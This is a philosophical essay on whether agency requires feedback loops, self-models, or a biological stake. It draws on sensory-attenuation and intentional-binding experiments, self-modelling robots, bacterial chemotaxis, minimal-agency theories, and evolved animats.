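If the sense of effort comes from the command, a system without loops could have the signal that this sense depends on. The network in the parcel sorter could send a copy of each command forward to a unit that registers the command's strength. This would create an internal loop only if the copy influenced earlier parts of the network. James's account of physical effort requires sensations to return from the body, and the sorter receives nothing from its arm. For Biran, the will must sense the body's resistance, so a machine that registered none would have no self to do the willing. On any of these theories, the right signals might not be enough to produce a feeling.

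The cost theories require even less of a system. A stateless map could take the reward as its input, apply the formula above, and select strong control whenever the reward was more than 5. It would need alternatives to choose between and a limit on what it could do at once, but not a loop. However, an ordinary feed-forward network goes through the same number of steps for every input, so it cannot spend more steps on a difficult photograph than on an easy one. Engineers can partly remove this limitation by letting the network stop early when the answer is clear, but its longest path would still set a maximum number of steps, whereas a network with loops could keep going.

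On Massin's definition, the sorter makes an effort when it pushes a heavy parcel, if it has a goal. If the parcel doesn't move, however, the sorter cannot respond by pushing harder. Similarly, of the two heaters, only the one with a thermometer supplies more power when someone opens the window. If trying harder means responding to a lack of success, it requires feedback about the results of the action. A feed-forward system could still increase its force in advance if a sensor detected that the next parcel was heavy.

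Keeping a resolution, by contrast, requires retaining a thought over time. James's drinker has to hold a thought in mind while other thoughts compete with it, and Holton's smoker has to remember on Wednesday what she resolved on Sunday. A stateless map can do neither. A long enough chain of delays could in principle preserve the resolution until Wednesday, but engineers would have to make the chain long enough in advance to outlast the longest temptation the system would ever face.

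## Does an agent need a model of itself?

A woman who resolved on Sunday not to smoke has to recognise on Wednesday that the resolution was hers, and it helps if she knows her own weaknesses. This suggests that a will depends on a self-model, an internal picture of oneself. The claim that an agent needs a self-model can mean that it needs one to act at all, to feel like the author of its actions, or to govern its own life. A creature might act without feeling that it acts, and it might act and have that feeling without ever asking which of its desires to follow. Most of the experiments concern the feeling of authorship.

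### Predicting one's own touch

The comparator model, which began as a theory of how the brain controls movement, is a common explanation of this feeling. When a woman reaches out to press a doorbell, it works roughly like this:

1. She intends to press the button, and her motor system works out a command for her muscles.
2. An efference copy of the command goes to a forward model, which predicts how the movement will go and what it will feel like.
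3. Her motor system compares the prediction with the movement she intended, so it can correct a bad command early.
4. Her finger moves, and her eyes, skin and joints send back information about what happened.
5. Her motor system compares this information with the prediction. If they match, she feels that she moved her finger. If someone has knocked her elbow, they don't match, and the movement does not feel like hers.

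The forward model is a self-model, because it represents how her own body responds to her commands.

The brain also seems to use these predictions to weaken the sensations that people cause themselves, which may be why it is so hard to tickle oneself. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) analyses a task that measures this weakening. A lever presses on a person's left index finger, and she then tries to reproduce the force, either by pressing towards that finger with her right one or by moving a slider that controls the lever's motor. People are fairly accurate with the slider but press too hard with the finger. In a group of 121 people, someone who chose 2 newtons with the slider would typically press with about 3.2 newtons directly, so a force they made themselves felt about 38 per cent weaker.

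Valè and colleagues tested whether pressing hard with one finger simply dulls sensation in the other. They used data from an experiment in which the apparatus passed on half, all or twice the force of the right finger. The estimated weakening of the touch was almost the same each time, although people had to press much harder in one condition than in another. *Predictions of bimanual self-touch determine the temporal tuning of somatosensory perception* describes more direct evidence that prediction weakens the touch. When people expect their right hand to touch their left but it misses, a touch on the left hand still feels weaker. It does not feel weaker if they deliberately stop the right hand short. The brain also revises its predictions. Kilteni and Ehrsson (2024), in *Dynamic changes in somatosensory and cerebellar activity mediate temporal recalibration of self-touch*, found that self-touch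 felt less weakened after people had repeatedly felt their own touches arrive late.

Some people with schizophrenia feel that an outside force controls their movements, which the comparator model would attribute to faulty predictions. Valè and colleagues estimated that self-made forces felt 27 per cent weaker to a group of patients and 41 per cent weaker to a comparison group. The groups were small, and the difference was barely distinguishable from zero. This weakening is also less general than the model might suggest. *Behavioural and electrophysiological correlates of sensory attenuation*, a virtual-reality study, found it for sounds but not for touch. FORRT's *A New Look at Sensory Attenuation* records a failed attempt to replicate it for vision.

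Even when the weakening occurs, it is not a feeling of authorship. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, notes that this feeling also depends on factors such as effort, emotion and the social situation. Kong adds that people can feel they made a decision without moving, so comparing predicted and actual movement could not explain every case.

Where the comparator model applies, it requires a self-model, a loop through the world, and enough memory to keep the prediction until the feedback arrives. A parcel sorter without feedback from its arm could predict how the arm would move, but it would have nothing to compare the prediction with. The model does not require an internal loop, because a chain of delays could hold the prediction, and the result of the comparison could go to a separate output instead of back to the part that issues commands.

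### Actions and their effects seem closer in time

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, studied authorship without asking people whether they felt it. Nine people watched a clock hand and judged when they had pressed a key or heard a tone. When the key press caused a tone a quarter of a second later, they placed the press 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier than when each occurred alone, so the two events seemed 61 milliseconds closer together. In another condition, a magnetic pulse to the brain made the person's hand twitch before the tone. People then placed the twitch 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later than when each occurred alone, so the gap seemed longer.

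Haggard and colleagues called the shortening intentional binding, and other researchers began using it to measure the sense of agency. But people may just perceive any cause and its effect as closer together. According to *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, the effect disappeared when researchers led people to believe that their action had not caused the outcome. In a 2019 virtual-reality experiment, the shortening was as large when people watched a virtual hand press a button as when they pressed it themselves.

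Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, could not reproduce the 2019 result. In their first experiment, 26 people estimated intervals that averaged 467 milliseconds. Their estimates averaged 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button, 335 when they watched a virtual hand press it, and 308 when the button moved by itself. Intention therefore seems to add to the effect of causation. But *The sense of agency in near and far space* calls it a misinterpretation to treat binding as a measure of the sense of agency. Kong also reports that binding often does not correlate with how much control people say they feel.

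### Can people be wrong about what they did?

*Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) argues that people infer their own authorship in much the same way as they infer other causes. If you looked at a tree on a windless day and twice thought that a particular branch was about to move just before it did, you would probably start to feel that you were moving it. You would not feel this if the thought came after the movement, if a different branch moved, or if you saw a lumberjack shaking the tree. Wegner and Wheatley think the same holds for moving your own arm. People experience an action as willed when a thought comes just before it and fits it, and no other cause is obvious.

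They tested the timing with pairs of people who moved a cursor together over a screen full of small objects. One of each pair was secretly working for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The other heard the word "swan" through headphones 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. People were more likely to say they had intended the stop if they heard the word 1 or 5 seconds before it. However, they really were moving the cursor with someone else and may have thought of the stop as a joint action, which makes the result less dramatic.

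Marvan (2021), in *Was Wegner rejecting mental causality?*, holds that Wegner aimed to show only that the feeling of agency is not a fully reliable guide to what caused an action. Wegner's work is often taken to show that intentions never cause actions, which Marvan considers a misreading.

Direct stimulation of the brain can produce an even stronger illusion. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during tumour surgery. A weak current in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made patients want to move their lips or a hand, arm or foot. With a stronger current, they believed they had moved, although recordings showed no activity in their muscles. Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, quotes one patient as saying, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" Stimulating the premotor cortex,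 further forward, made patients move their limbs or mouths, but they firmly denied having moved.

Desmurget's team stimulated each region in only three or four patients. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* reports that magnetic pulses to a parietal area produced no sensation of movement, though the bursts were shorter and mostly targeted a different spot. If Desmurget's result is right, a prediction may be enough to make people feel that they have moved, without feedback from any actual movement. This would be a problem for a comparator model in which the feeling always depends on a match between prediction and feedback.

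The parietal patients felt that they had acted when they had not. Wegner and Wheatley give examples of the reverse, in which people act without feeling that they are acting. These are better examples than the premotor patients, because the current moved those patients' limbs and they did not act either. People at a Ouija board spell out messages while feeling that the pointer moves by itself. Someone who absent-mindedly drives to work on her day off steers and brakes for reasons, without much sense of having willed the trip. *Consciousness, Intentionality, and Causality* (1999) would presumably call her driving intentional but not voluntary, since it holds that intentional acts need no awareness while voluntary acts require self-awareness.

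The feeling of authorship is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for acting. If it requires a self-model, it does not follow that acting does.

### Governing one's own desires

Human beings also judge and sometimes resist their own desires. Frankfurt claimed that only persons care which of their desires move them to act. Caring about this involves a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's own desires. A drug addict who hates his addiction has one, because he wants a different desire to move him. Frankfurt called an addict who doesn't care which desire moves him a wanton.

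Having a second-order desire requires representing one's own desires, which is a kind of self-model. But Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and it is unclear why an addict's desire not to crave a drug should count as what he really wants any more than the craving does. If he needs a third-order desire to support the second, the same question arises about the third.

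To avoid this, David Velleman proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the agent's role. Elsewhere, he connected agency with a desire to understand oneself. If a woman thinks of herself as someone who walks to work, walking today makes sense to her, which gives her an extra motive to do it. Her self-model would then help produce her actions as well as describe them. But people often do things that make no sense to them, and seeing himself as a coward does not give a man a good reason to run away.

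Michael Bratman holds that people govern themselves through policies about which desires to treat as reasons. A manager might have a policy of giving no weight to her wish for revenge when she decides whom to promote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman argues that such policies represent where she stands because they connect what she does now with her past and future. Christopher Franklin has questioned whether a policy's role in connecting a person's life over time can explain where she stands at a given moment. Someone may follow an old policy that she no longer endorses.

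Thomas Metzinger's theory concerns the experience of willing. He claims that nobody has an inner thing that is a self. The brain contains a model of the whole organism, and people mistake it for a self because they do not notice that it is a model. In conscious volition, the brain represents the modelled self as directed at a goal, such as having the window open. A system without a self-model might open windows, but it would not experience itself as wanting to. Dan Zahavi objects that Metzinger refutes only one conception of the self, and that a person could still have one in a more modest sense, as the point of view that belongs to her experiences.

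Frankfurt and Bratman make a good case that governing oneself requires some representation of one's own motives. Bratman's policies also require memory, because they have to last. The representation itself does not require an internal loop. In a network without cycles, one layer could register how strong two competing desires are, and the next could block whichever desire a built-in policy rules out. Whether these states would be desires is a separate question. These accounts leave open whether simpler agents need self-models. Frankfurt holds that spiders act, and that wantons, who do not care which of their desires move them, act too.

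### The good-regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby stated a theorem in the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The theorem provides an argument that anything able to control its surroundings must contain a model.

The heated room described earlier needs 7.5 kW to stay at 20 °C with the window shut and about 9.4 kW with it open. A regulator that matched the power to the window would produce 20 °C every time, while one that chose between the two powers at random would sometimes produce 17 or nearly 24 °C. Conant and Ashby judged regulators by how little the outcome varies, as measured by entropy. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Its responses therefore form a mapping from states to actions, here from "shut" to 7.5 kW and from "open" to 9.4 kW,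 and they called this mapping a model.

The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. A heater with a switch on the window frame would satisfy it with only two stored numbers, though it could not predict anything. The theorem measures only how steady the outcome is, so a heater that always kept the room at 40 °C would also count as a good regulator. The theorem does not explain how the regulator detects the system's state. Above all, the model is of the room, so the theorem does not show that a regulator needs a model of itself.

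Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a stricter result for feedback controllers in the 1970s. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a certain kind of disturbance, even when its settings are slightly off, must contain a model of the process that generates the disturbance. The heater in the first section could remove its last third of a degree of error with a term that grows for as long as the error lasts. That term serves as a model of a constant disturbance, and is not a model of the heater either.

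In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) discuss a simple vehicle that seems to regulate itself without a model. Such a vehicle can have two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. If a lamp is on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings towards the lamp. Horibe and Suzuki report that recent mathematical work makes it possible to attribute a model even to vehicles like this. But if every successful regulator has a model in this sense, we learn nothing about what is inside an agent by saying that it needs one.

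### Inverse models

Systems without feedback often depend on models more than systems with it. A forward model goes from a command to its result, and an inverse model goes from the desired result to the command. For the room with the window shut, T = 5 + 2P is a forward model. Rearranging it gives the inverse model

P = (T − 5) / 2,

which yields 7.5 kW for a temperature of 20 °C. Suppose an engineer gets the inverse wrong and sets both heaters' basic power at 6 kW. The feed-forward heater brings the room to only 17 °C. The heater with a thermometer, which adds 5 kW for each degree of shortfall, brings it to about 19.7 °C. Feedback makes up for most of the error in the model, so a system without feedback needs a more accurate model to do equally well.

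Evolution can also build in such a model. Horibe and Suzuki describe how the bacterium *E. coli* responds to a rise in temperature by suppressing genes for respiration before the oxygen runs out. The response works because, where these bacteria live, warmth usually comes before a lack of oxygen. If that pattern reverses, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response.

The heater's inverse model is about the room, but a system can also control its own body. Suppose each ampere of current turns the parcel sorter's arm by 10 degrees. To turn it by 40 degrees, the network has to send 4 amperes, and 10 degrees per ampere is a fact about the sorter itself. One could call this a very small self-model. However, the sorter can use this fact only to set the current, and not, for example, to predict whether its arm would hit someone standing beside the belt.

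It seems reasonable to count a built-in inverse as a self-model only if it contains information about the system that the system can use for more than one purpose. By this standard, the sorter has no self-model. The system does not have to be able to revise the information, since a person who could no longer learn would still know how long her arms were.

### Robots that learn their own shape

Some robots clearly meet this standard. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that started with no model of how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several models of itself that could explain the result. Then it chose a next movement for which these models predicted different results. After 16 such movements, it used the best model to work out a way of walking. When the researchers shortened one of its legs,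 it revised the model and found a different gait.

Kwiatkowski and Lipson (2019) tested how much a self-model can do without feedback. They used a robot arm's random movements to train a neural network to predict where each command would take the arm. The arm then had to pick up small objects and put them in a container. It always succeeded when it could correct its position along the way. When it relied on the self-model alone, it succeeded 44 per cent of the time.

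In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Lipson and others had a robot arm move in front of five cameras for about three hours. From the recordings, a neural network learned to predict whether the arm's body would fill any given point in space, based on the angles of its joints. The robot could use these predictions to reach a target and to avoid an obstacle. The network keeps no state between inputs and has no internal loop, so a self-model can be entirely feed-forward.

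Later systems need less equipment. In 2025 Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson reported robots that learned to simulate themselves from brief video of their own movements. The robots used the simulation to plan movements and to detect and recover from damage. To notice damage, a robot has to compare the model's predictions with what happens, so it needs feedback from the results of its movements. But a robot with a fixed model, or none, can perform the same movement as long as nothing changes. These experiments show that self-models make robots more adaptable, but not that a robot needs one in order to act.

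### Acting without thinking of oneself

Davidson requires an agent to know what it is doing under some description, and this is a more direct reason to think that acting requires a self-model. A man who knows that he is trying to make ten copies seems to be thinking about himself.

The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag so that he could tell him about it. He had wanted that shopper to stop making a mess all along, but he rearranged the bag in his own trolley only when he realised that he was the shopper and thought, "I am making a mess." This suggests that some actions depend on representing oneself as oneself.

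But Perry also argued that a thought can concern something without representing it. A child who looks out of the window and says "It's raining" is talking about the weather where she is, even if she has never thought about other places. A frog that sees a fly ahead does not need to represent whose tongue should catch it, because its visual system only ever guides its own tongue. It would need to represent itself if it had to choose between several frogs' tongues. Davidson would probably deny that the frog acts, but his reason would be that it has no language and so no beliefs.

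Even animals that look simple may represent facts about themselves. When a cricket chirps, its singing circuit sends its auditory system a signal, called an efference copy, that reduces its response to its own noise. This signal may indicate little more than that the cricket is chirping now. Bumblebees seem to represent more. When Sridhar Ravi and colleagues (2020) had bees fly through gaps of different widths, the bees spent longer inspecting the narrow ones and turned sideways to pass through gaps smaller than their wingspan. They apparently took their own size into account, so insects are not clear examples of agents without self-models.

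The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards food by comparing the present concentration of nutrients with the concentration a few seconds earlier. This requires a short memory and a feedback loop in which the bacterium's movements change what it senses next. It apparently doesn't require the bacterium to represent itself. If bacteria have the minimal agency that some philosophers attribute to them, acting does not require a self-model.

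## Does an agent need to be alive or have something at stake?

A bacterium that cannot find food dies, whereas a heater that fails to warm a room is no worse off. Some philosophers and biologists think this is why the bacterium is an agent and the heater is not, even if the heater has a thermometer. The standard theory of action answers a different question. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, separates the question of which parts of a system's behaviour are actions from whether the system is an agent at all. Philosophers have mostly studied healthy adults, who are obviously agents, so they have concentrated on actions. Wong argues that for a bacterium or a parcel sorter, one has to ask first whether it is an agent.

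### Three conditions for minimal agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in an environment, and derives three conditions for agency from it.

The condition of individuality requires an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings. A living cell does this by producing the membrane that separates it from the water around it. A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, form a "workplace" only because people find it useful to group them.

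A system has norms only if it can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. A cell can, because it may fail to keep itself going. A planet only follows the laws of nature, which it cannot fail to do. In the simplest organisms, the norms follow from what the organism needs to survive.

Interactional asymmetry requires an agent to regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, and not just undergo them. This doesn't mean that the agent must supply most of the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Statistics about which changes come first will not always identify an agent either. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way, except at the moment they leave the edge. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent changes the conditions of the interaction, which they express roughly as

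dS/dt = F(S, E),  dE/dt = G(S, E),  Δp = H(S).

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. The first two equations are symmetrical because the change in each state depends on both states. But F and G also depend on background conditions, such as whether the diver has ground under her feet. In the third equation, the agent can change some of these conditions, p, at certain times. When the diver jumps, she no longer has ground under her feet, and gravity pulls her down.

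A system has to meet all three conditions, as the examples from *Defining Agency* show:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Does the interaction serve its own norms? | Does it regulate the interaction? | Is it an agent here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | Yes, if the cell benefits | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
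| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the formal definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down without the network. The network must also adjust its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of these processes going. Even a very simple cell that pumps ions through its membrane may qualify, so the lower limit of agency on this account is at about the simplest forms of life.

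### How a bacterium climbs a sugar gradient

*E. coli* compares present and recent concentrations of sugar in the following way:

1. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, driven by rotating filaments called flagella.
2. Receptors on its surface bind sugar. When they bind more, they send less of the chemical signal that makes the flagella reverse.
3. Enzymes slowly add small chemical tags to the receptors or remove them, until the signal returns to its usual level. The tags therefore reflect the concentration over the last few seconds, and the signal reflects how far the present concentration differs from it.
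4. If the concentration is rising, the flagella reverse less often and the bacterium keeps swimming. Otherwise they soon reverse, and it tumbles and sets off in a random new direction.

The bacterium drifts towards the sugar because its runs last longer when conditions are improving. It doesn't aim at the sugar or need a map of the gradient. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has access only to a series of changes in one intensity, not to its own movement through space.

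A bacterium needs a memory to gather near sugar by changing how often it tumbles. If a bacterium without one tumbled less often wherever there was plenty of sugar, it would not gather there, because it would make long runs out of the sugary water as readily as into it. But a bacterium that swam more slowly where there was more sugar would spend more of its time there, without remembering anything.

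The behaviour involves three loops. The first runs through the world. The second is internal, with the receptors' activity affecting their tags and the tags affecting the receptors' activity. It works like the term that the heater needed to remove its last third of a degree of error, though a chain of delays could make the same comparison without an internal loop. In the third, the sugar provides energy and material with which the bacterium maintains its membrane, receptors and flagella, and so keeps swimming. For Barandiaran and colleagues, this third loop is what gives the bacterium a stake in the result.

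However, the swimming and the feeding are less closely connected than this suggests. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use and ignores some that it can. Its receptors respond to particular molecules, whether or not those molecules benefit the cell. This is awkward for the 2009 account, which treats a subsystem as an outside constraint on the organism if it follows a fixed rule regardless of the state of the whole. The account's own example is a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism, and Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to treat reflexes. *E. coli* also has receptors that respond to changes in its own energy supply, and swimming guided by these fits the account better.

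### Is it the missing loop or the missing stake?

The heater without a thermometer fails all three conditions. Its manufacturer determined where it begins and ends, its owner chose 20 °C, and it does not adjust to anything in the room. A thermometer would let it adjust, but its owner would still choose the temperature. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as programs that optimise a fixed function. The heater with a thermometer already has a loop through the world, so it fails to be an agent because it does not maintain itself.

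A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low is a harder case. It has feedback, and it must reach the charger to keep running. But its body stays intact when it stops. It can sit in a cupboard with a flat battery for a year and then be recharged, while most bacteria would fall apart if they stopped repairing themselves for that long. Some bacteria do survive for years as dormant spores, so the stronger reason for excluding the robot may be that none of its parts produces or repairs any other.

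A system that maintains itself must be affected by the results of what it does, but it does not always need information about them. When *E. coli* responds to warmth by suppressing genes for respiration, as the previous section described, it acts before the oxygen runs out. The response is feed-forward, yet the bacterium is worse off if the oxygen does not run out. We can imagine an organism that did everything this way and lived or died by the results. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably not count it as an agent, because they describe action as compensating for a departure from a norm, and compensation requires some information about whether the departure remains.

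A stateless map could provide that compensation. Barandiaran and colleagues cite work on simulated agents that react only to their present input. Such an agent cannot detect the order of events while it stays still, but by moving it can sometimes turn a problem that seems to require memory into one that doesn't. So a feed-forward network could control an agent's movements, as long as the network was part of a system that maintained itself and sensed the results of those movements.

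*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium where Clémence Bergerot applied nearly the same three conditions to reinforcement learning systems. She found rudimentary versions of all three. But designers set the rewards and decide where the system ends and its environment begins, so she concluded that these systems have only limited agency-like capacities.

### Lower limits without self-maintenance

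Tyler Burge sets the lower limit of agency in a similar place, but for a different reason. In work published in 2009 and 2010, he described a primitive agency that consists of coordinated behaviour by the whole organism and does not require the organism to represent anything. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that swims by beating thousands of tiny hairs, can act in this sense. Digestion keeps an organism alive, but it is not an action because only a part of the organism does it.

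Burge says that primitive actions come from an organism's central behavioural capacities. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, asks what "central" means. Requiring a central nervous system would exclude paramecia, and requiring a cell nucleus would exclude bacteria. Pollon argues that Burge's account is trivial because no observation could refute it. He proposes that the most basic agents move towards the place that best balances their needs, which often conflict. An alga, for example, needs light but can be damaged by too much of it. Researchers can test this by changing the conditions and seeing where the organism goes.

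Neither coordination nor wholeness obviously requires feedback. The parcel sorter's camera, network and arm all work together in a push. Wong suggests that primitive agency might leave room for artificial agents, since it does not necessarily require reasons or a mind. To exclude the sorter on Burge's view, one would have to argue that only organisms qualify, or that a machine's behaviour never belongs to the machine as a whole. Pollon's view seems to require a loop through the world, because an organism looking for the best place has to sense how conditions change as it moves.

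Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, thinks that philosophers make elementary agency hard to explain when they start from human intentional action, so she asks what minimal conditions simpler behaviour must meet to count as agency. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists her among researchers who have proposed that an agent can represent a goal without using anything like a sentence. A cat that pounces on a mouse might represent its goal as the movements required, or as a location on a kind of map. If such representations mark the lower limit of agency, that limit probably lies above bacteria but well below creatures that can give reasons.

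A feed-forward network could contain a state that encodes a movement and its target, so requiring an agent to represent goals would not in itself exclude such a network. According to the encyclopedia, which cites Frankfurt's account of guidance, some researchers also require every agent to have some control over what it does. An agent would then need feedback for the same reason as the coasting driver, whether or not it had anything at stake.

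### Goals that do not serve survival

People climb dangerous mountains, go on hunger strike and smoke. If all norms came from survival, these would be failures, or not actions at all. The objection also applies to much simpler cases, such as a cat using her own energy to warm her kittens. Taken literally, the 2009 definition does not count her as an agent in this interaction, because it requires that an agent's adjustments help to maintain its own processes. Yet *Defining Agency* describes her as driving the interaction.

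Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that survival is only one source of norms. They think an agent may also act to maintain its habits or the coherence of its behaviour. They write that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and they deliberately leave room for agents without a metabolism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, describes their account as requiring metabolic self-maintenance, and concludes that artificial systems cannot have even minimal agency.

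In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama develop the idea about habits. Acting on a habit strengthens the connections in a person's brain, and sometimes the features of her surroundings, that make her likely to do it again, so the habit maintains itself. But a single habit is more like a parasite than a person. Norms arise only when many habits depend on one another. Someone who cycles to work, for instance, may rely on it to wake up, stay fit and see a friend on the way. If she stops cycling, the other habits suffer, so by the standards of her own way of life she ought to keep cycling, even if her survival does not depend on it.

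This approach can also explain mistakes that have nothing to do with survival. In an experiment by Jean Piaget, a baby repeatedly finds a toy in one hiding place, A. The experimenter then hides the toy in another place, B, as the baby watches, but the baby still reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama explain the error as a failure to coordinate the baby's goals with its established ways of moving.

They require goal-directed behaviour to start in relation to a goal, to compensate for disturbances or switch strategies along the way, and to end appropriately, for example when the agent registers success or gives up for a good reason. The parcel sorter might meet the first requirement, but it cannot meet the others without information about its parcels. A fast keystroke on its own would not meet all three either, though typing a whole sentence could.

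A further reason the habit proposal excludes a frozen network is that its connections no longer change, so repeating a behaviour does not strengthen it. The network could have acquired habits during training, but it no longer maintains them by acting on them. A trace outside the system might strengthen the behaviour instead, as when an animal wears a path that it then finds easier to follow. Without such a trace, a stateless system cannot sustain a habit. A robot that kept learning could perhaps develop a web of habits, and so have norms of its own, without a metabolism.

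A web of habits less clearly provides the right norms for people. The woman who stopped smoking on Sunday may have built her mornings and friendships around cigarettes. By the standards of those habits, turning down a cigarette on Wednesday would be a mistake. Barandiaran and Rama could point to other parts of her life that smoking disrupts, such as running. But people sometimes judge that almost everything about how they live is wrong, and a hunger striker may pursue a goal even though she expects to die for it, which would end all her habits. Habits probably cannot account for goals like these, though they account for many that survival cannot.

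### Is this agency or just life?

Sweating regulates the body's exchange of heat with its surroundings and helps to keep a person alive, but nobody would call it something the person does. The three conditions may therefore describe what living things have in common rather than what distinguishes action. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that sweating comes from a subsystem, whereas an agent acts as a whole. But Adler's results suggest that the bacterium's swimming also comes largely from a specialised subsystem. Barandiaran and colleagues could also reply that they are defining minimal agency and do not expect to capture every legitimate use of the word.

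Someone can think that organisms are agents without treating everything they do as action. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) argues that living systems can cause their own actions and that agency comes in degrees. But he rejects the literal claim that organisms purposively control their own development, because he finds little evidence for it. An embryo maintains itself, so on his view self-maintenance does not make every process in an organism an exercise of agency.

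Functionalists define agency by what a system can do, whatever it is made of. In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) holds that the essential ability is to model what would happen if one acted in different ways, and that artificial systems can have it. This definition excludes some systems that count as agents on the 2009 account, such as bacteria, which apparently do not compare possible futures before they tumble. It also includes some that the 2009 account excludes, such as a robot arm that uses a self-model to choose between movements but would not suffer if it chose badly. The network that makes the predictions can be entirely feed-forward, as it was in the 2022 robot arm.

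Part of the functionalist objection is mistaken, because the 2009 account does not require a system to have a particular origin or kind of chemistry. A bacterium that chemists had assembled a minute ago would qualify if it maintained itself. The account does require that a system sustain its own norms, and functionalists can reasonably ask why this matters. At the symposium that Facal describes, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that AI systems lack agency in the philosophical sense because others assign their goals. But Jeff Sebo warned against holding AI to stricter standards than people, whose goals also depend heavily on biology and upbringing.

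Defenders of the 2009 account can say that a person makes such goals her own because they become part of a life that goes better or worse for her. This seems true of most people, but it does not show that something must be at stake in every action, since a person can hum a tune or doodle without gaining or losing anything. If having a stake only means caring how things turn out, the standard theory already includes it as a pro attitude, and does not restrict pro attitudes to living things.

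## Can two systems behave alike while only one is an agent?

If agency depends on something inside a system, such as caring how things turn out, two systems could behave identically while only one is an agent. Albantakis's *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) describes a possible example. Two kinds of animat (simulated creatures) play a simple Tetris-like game perfectly, but she argues that one kind lacks something it would need to have goals of its own.

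### The block-catching game

Blocks fall one at a time through a world 16 units wide and 36 units high, drifting left or right. The animat is three units wide and moves along the bottom, and it has to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain has two sensors that switch on when a block is above them, two motors, and up to four hidden elements, each an on-off logic gate. Fifty separate populations started with no connections in their brains and evolved for 60,000 generations, with better players more likely to reproduce.

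Thirteen of the 50 populations produced animats with perfect scores. In six of these, the hidden elements sent signals back and forth. Albantakis calls the other seven feed-forward. But *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments of Increasing Complexity* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014), which describes the original experiment, reports that the hidden elements in these seven brains have connections back to themselves. In McCulloch and Pitts's terms, such nets are cyclic. These connections give the animat a memory, which it needs because it can tell a block's direction only by comparing two moments.

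Both kinds of animat therefore have a memory and an internal loop. They also have a loop through the world, because their movements change what their sensors detect next. The only relevant difference is that six of the brains have loops between different elements.

### What Φ measures

This difference matters in integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness. Its central measure, Φ (phi), indicates how far a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. Researchers calculate it roughly as follows:

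1. They take a set of elements in its present state and work out how much that state reveals about the set's previous state and its next one.
2. They divide the set into parts and replace the signals that run one way between the parts with random noise.
3. They measure how much information this cut destroys.
4. They repeat this for every possible cut. Φ is the loss from the least damaging one.

Suppose two switches, A and B, copy each other. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will be off and B on. Cutting the connection from A to B, by replacing its signal with noise, makes B's next state unpredictable, and cutting the connection from B to A does the same to A. If B copies A but A gets its signals from outside the pair, no signals run from B to A. Cutting in that direction has no effect on what either switch does next, so Φ is zero.

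The same holds for any purely feed-forward network, however large. *Consciousness* (2014) explains that its input comes from outside and its output affects nothing within it. According to the theory, a set of elements forms a single entity with its own border only if its Φ is above zero and higher than that of any overlapping set. In the animats with loops between elements, this entity consists of only the hidden elements, because nothing in the brain affects the sensors, and the motors affect nothing in the brain.

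### Goals for the observer and goals for the animat

An observer who takes the intentional stance can say that both kinds of animat are trying to catch small blocks. Albantakis agrees that this describes their behaviour perfectly, but points out that the researcher put that goal into the rules of the game. One could look for the goal inside the animats by measuring how much information their brains contain about the blocks beyond what the sensors show. In a similar game, even animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits, while the answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. The observer also chooses which features of the blocks to look for, so the result would not show that the information means anything to the animat.

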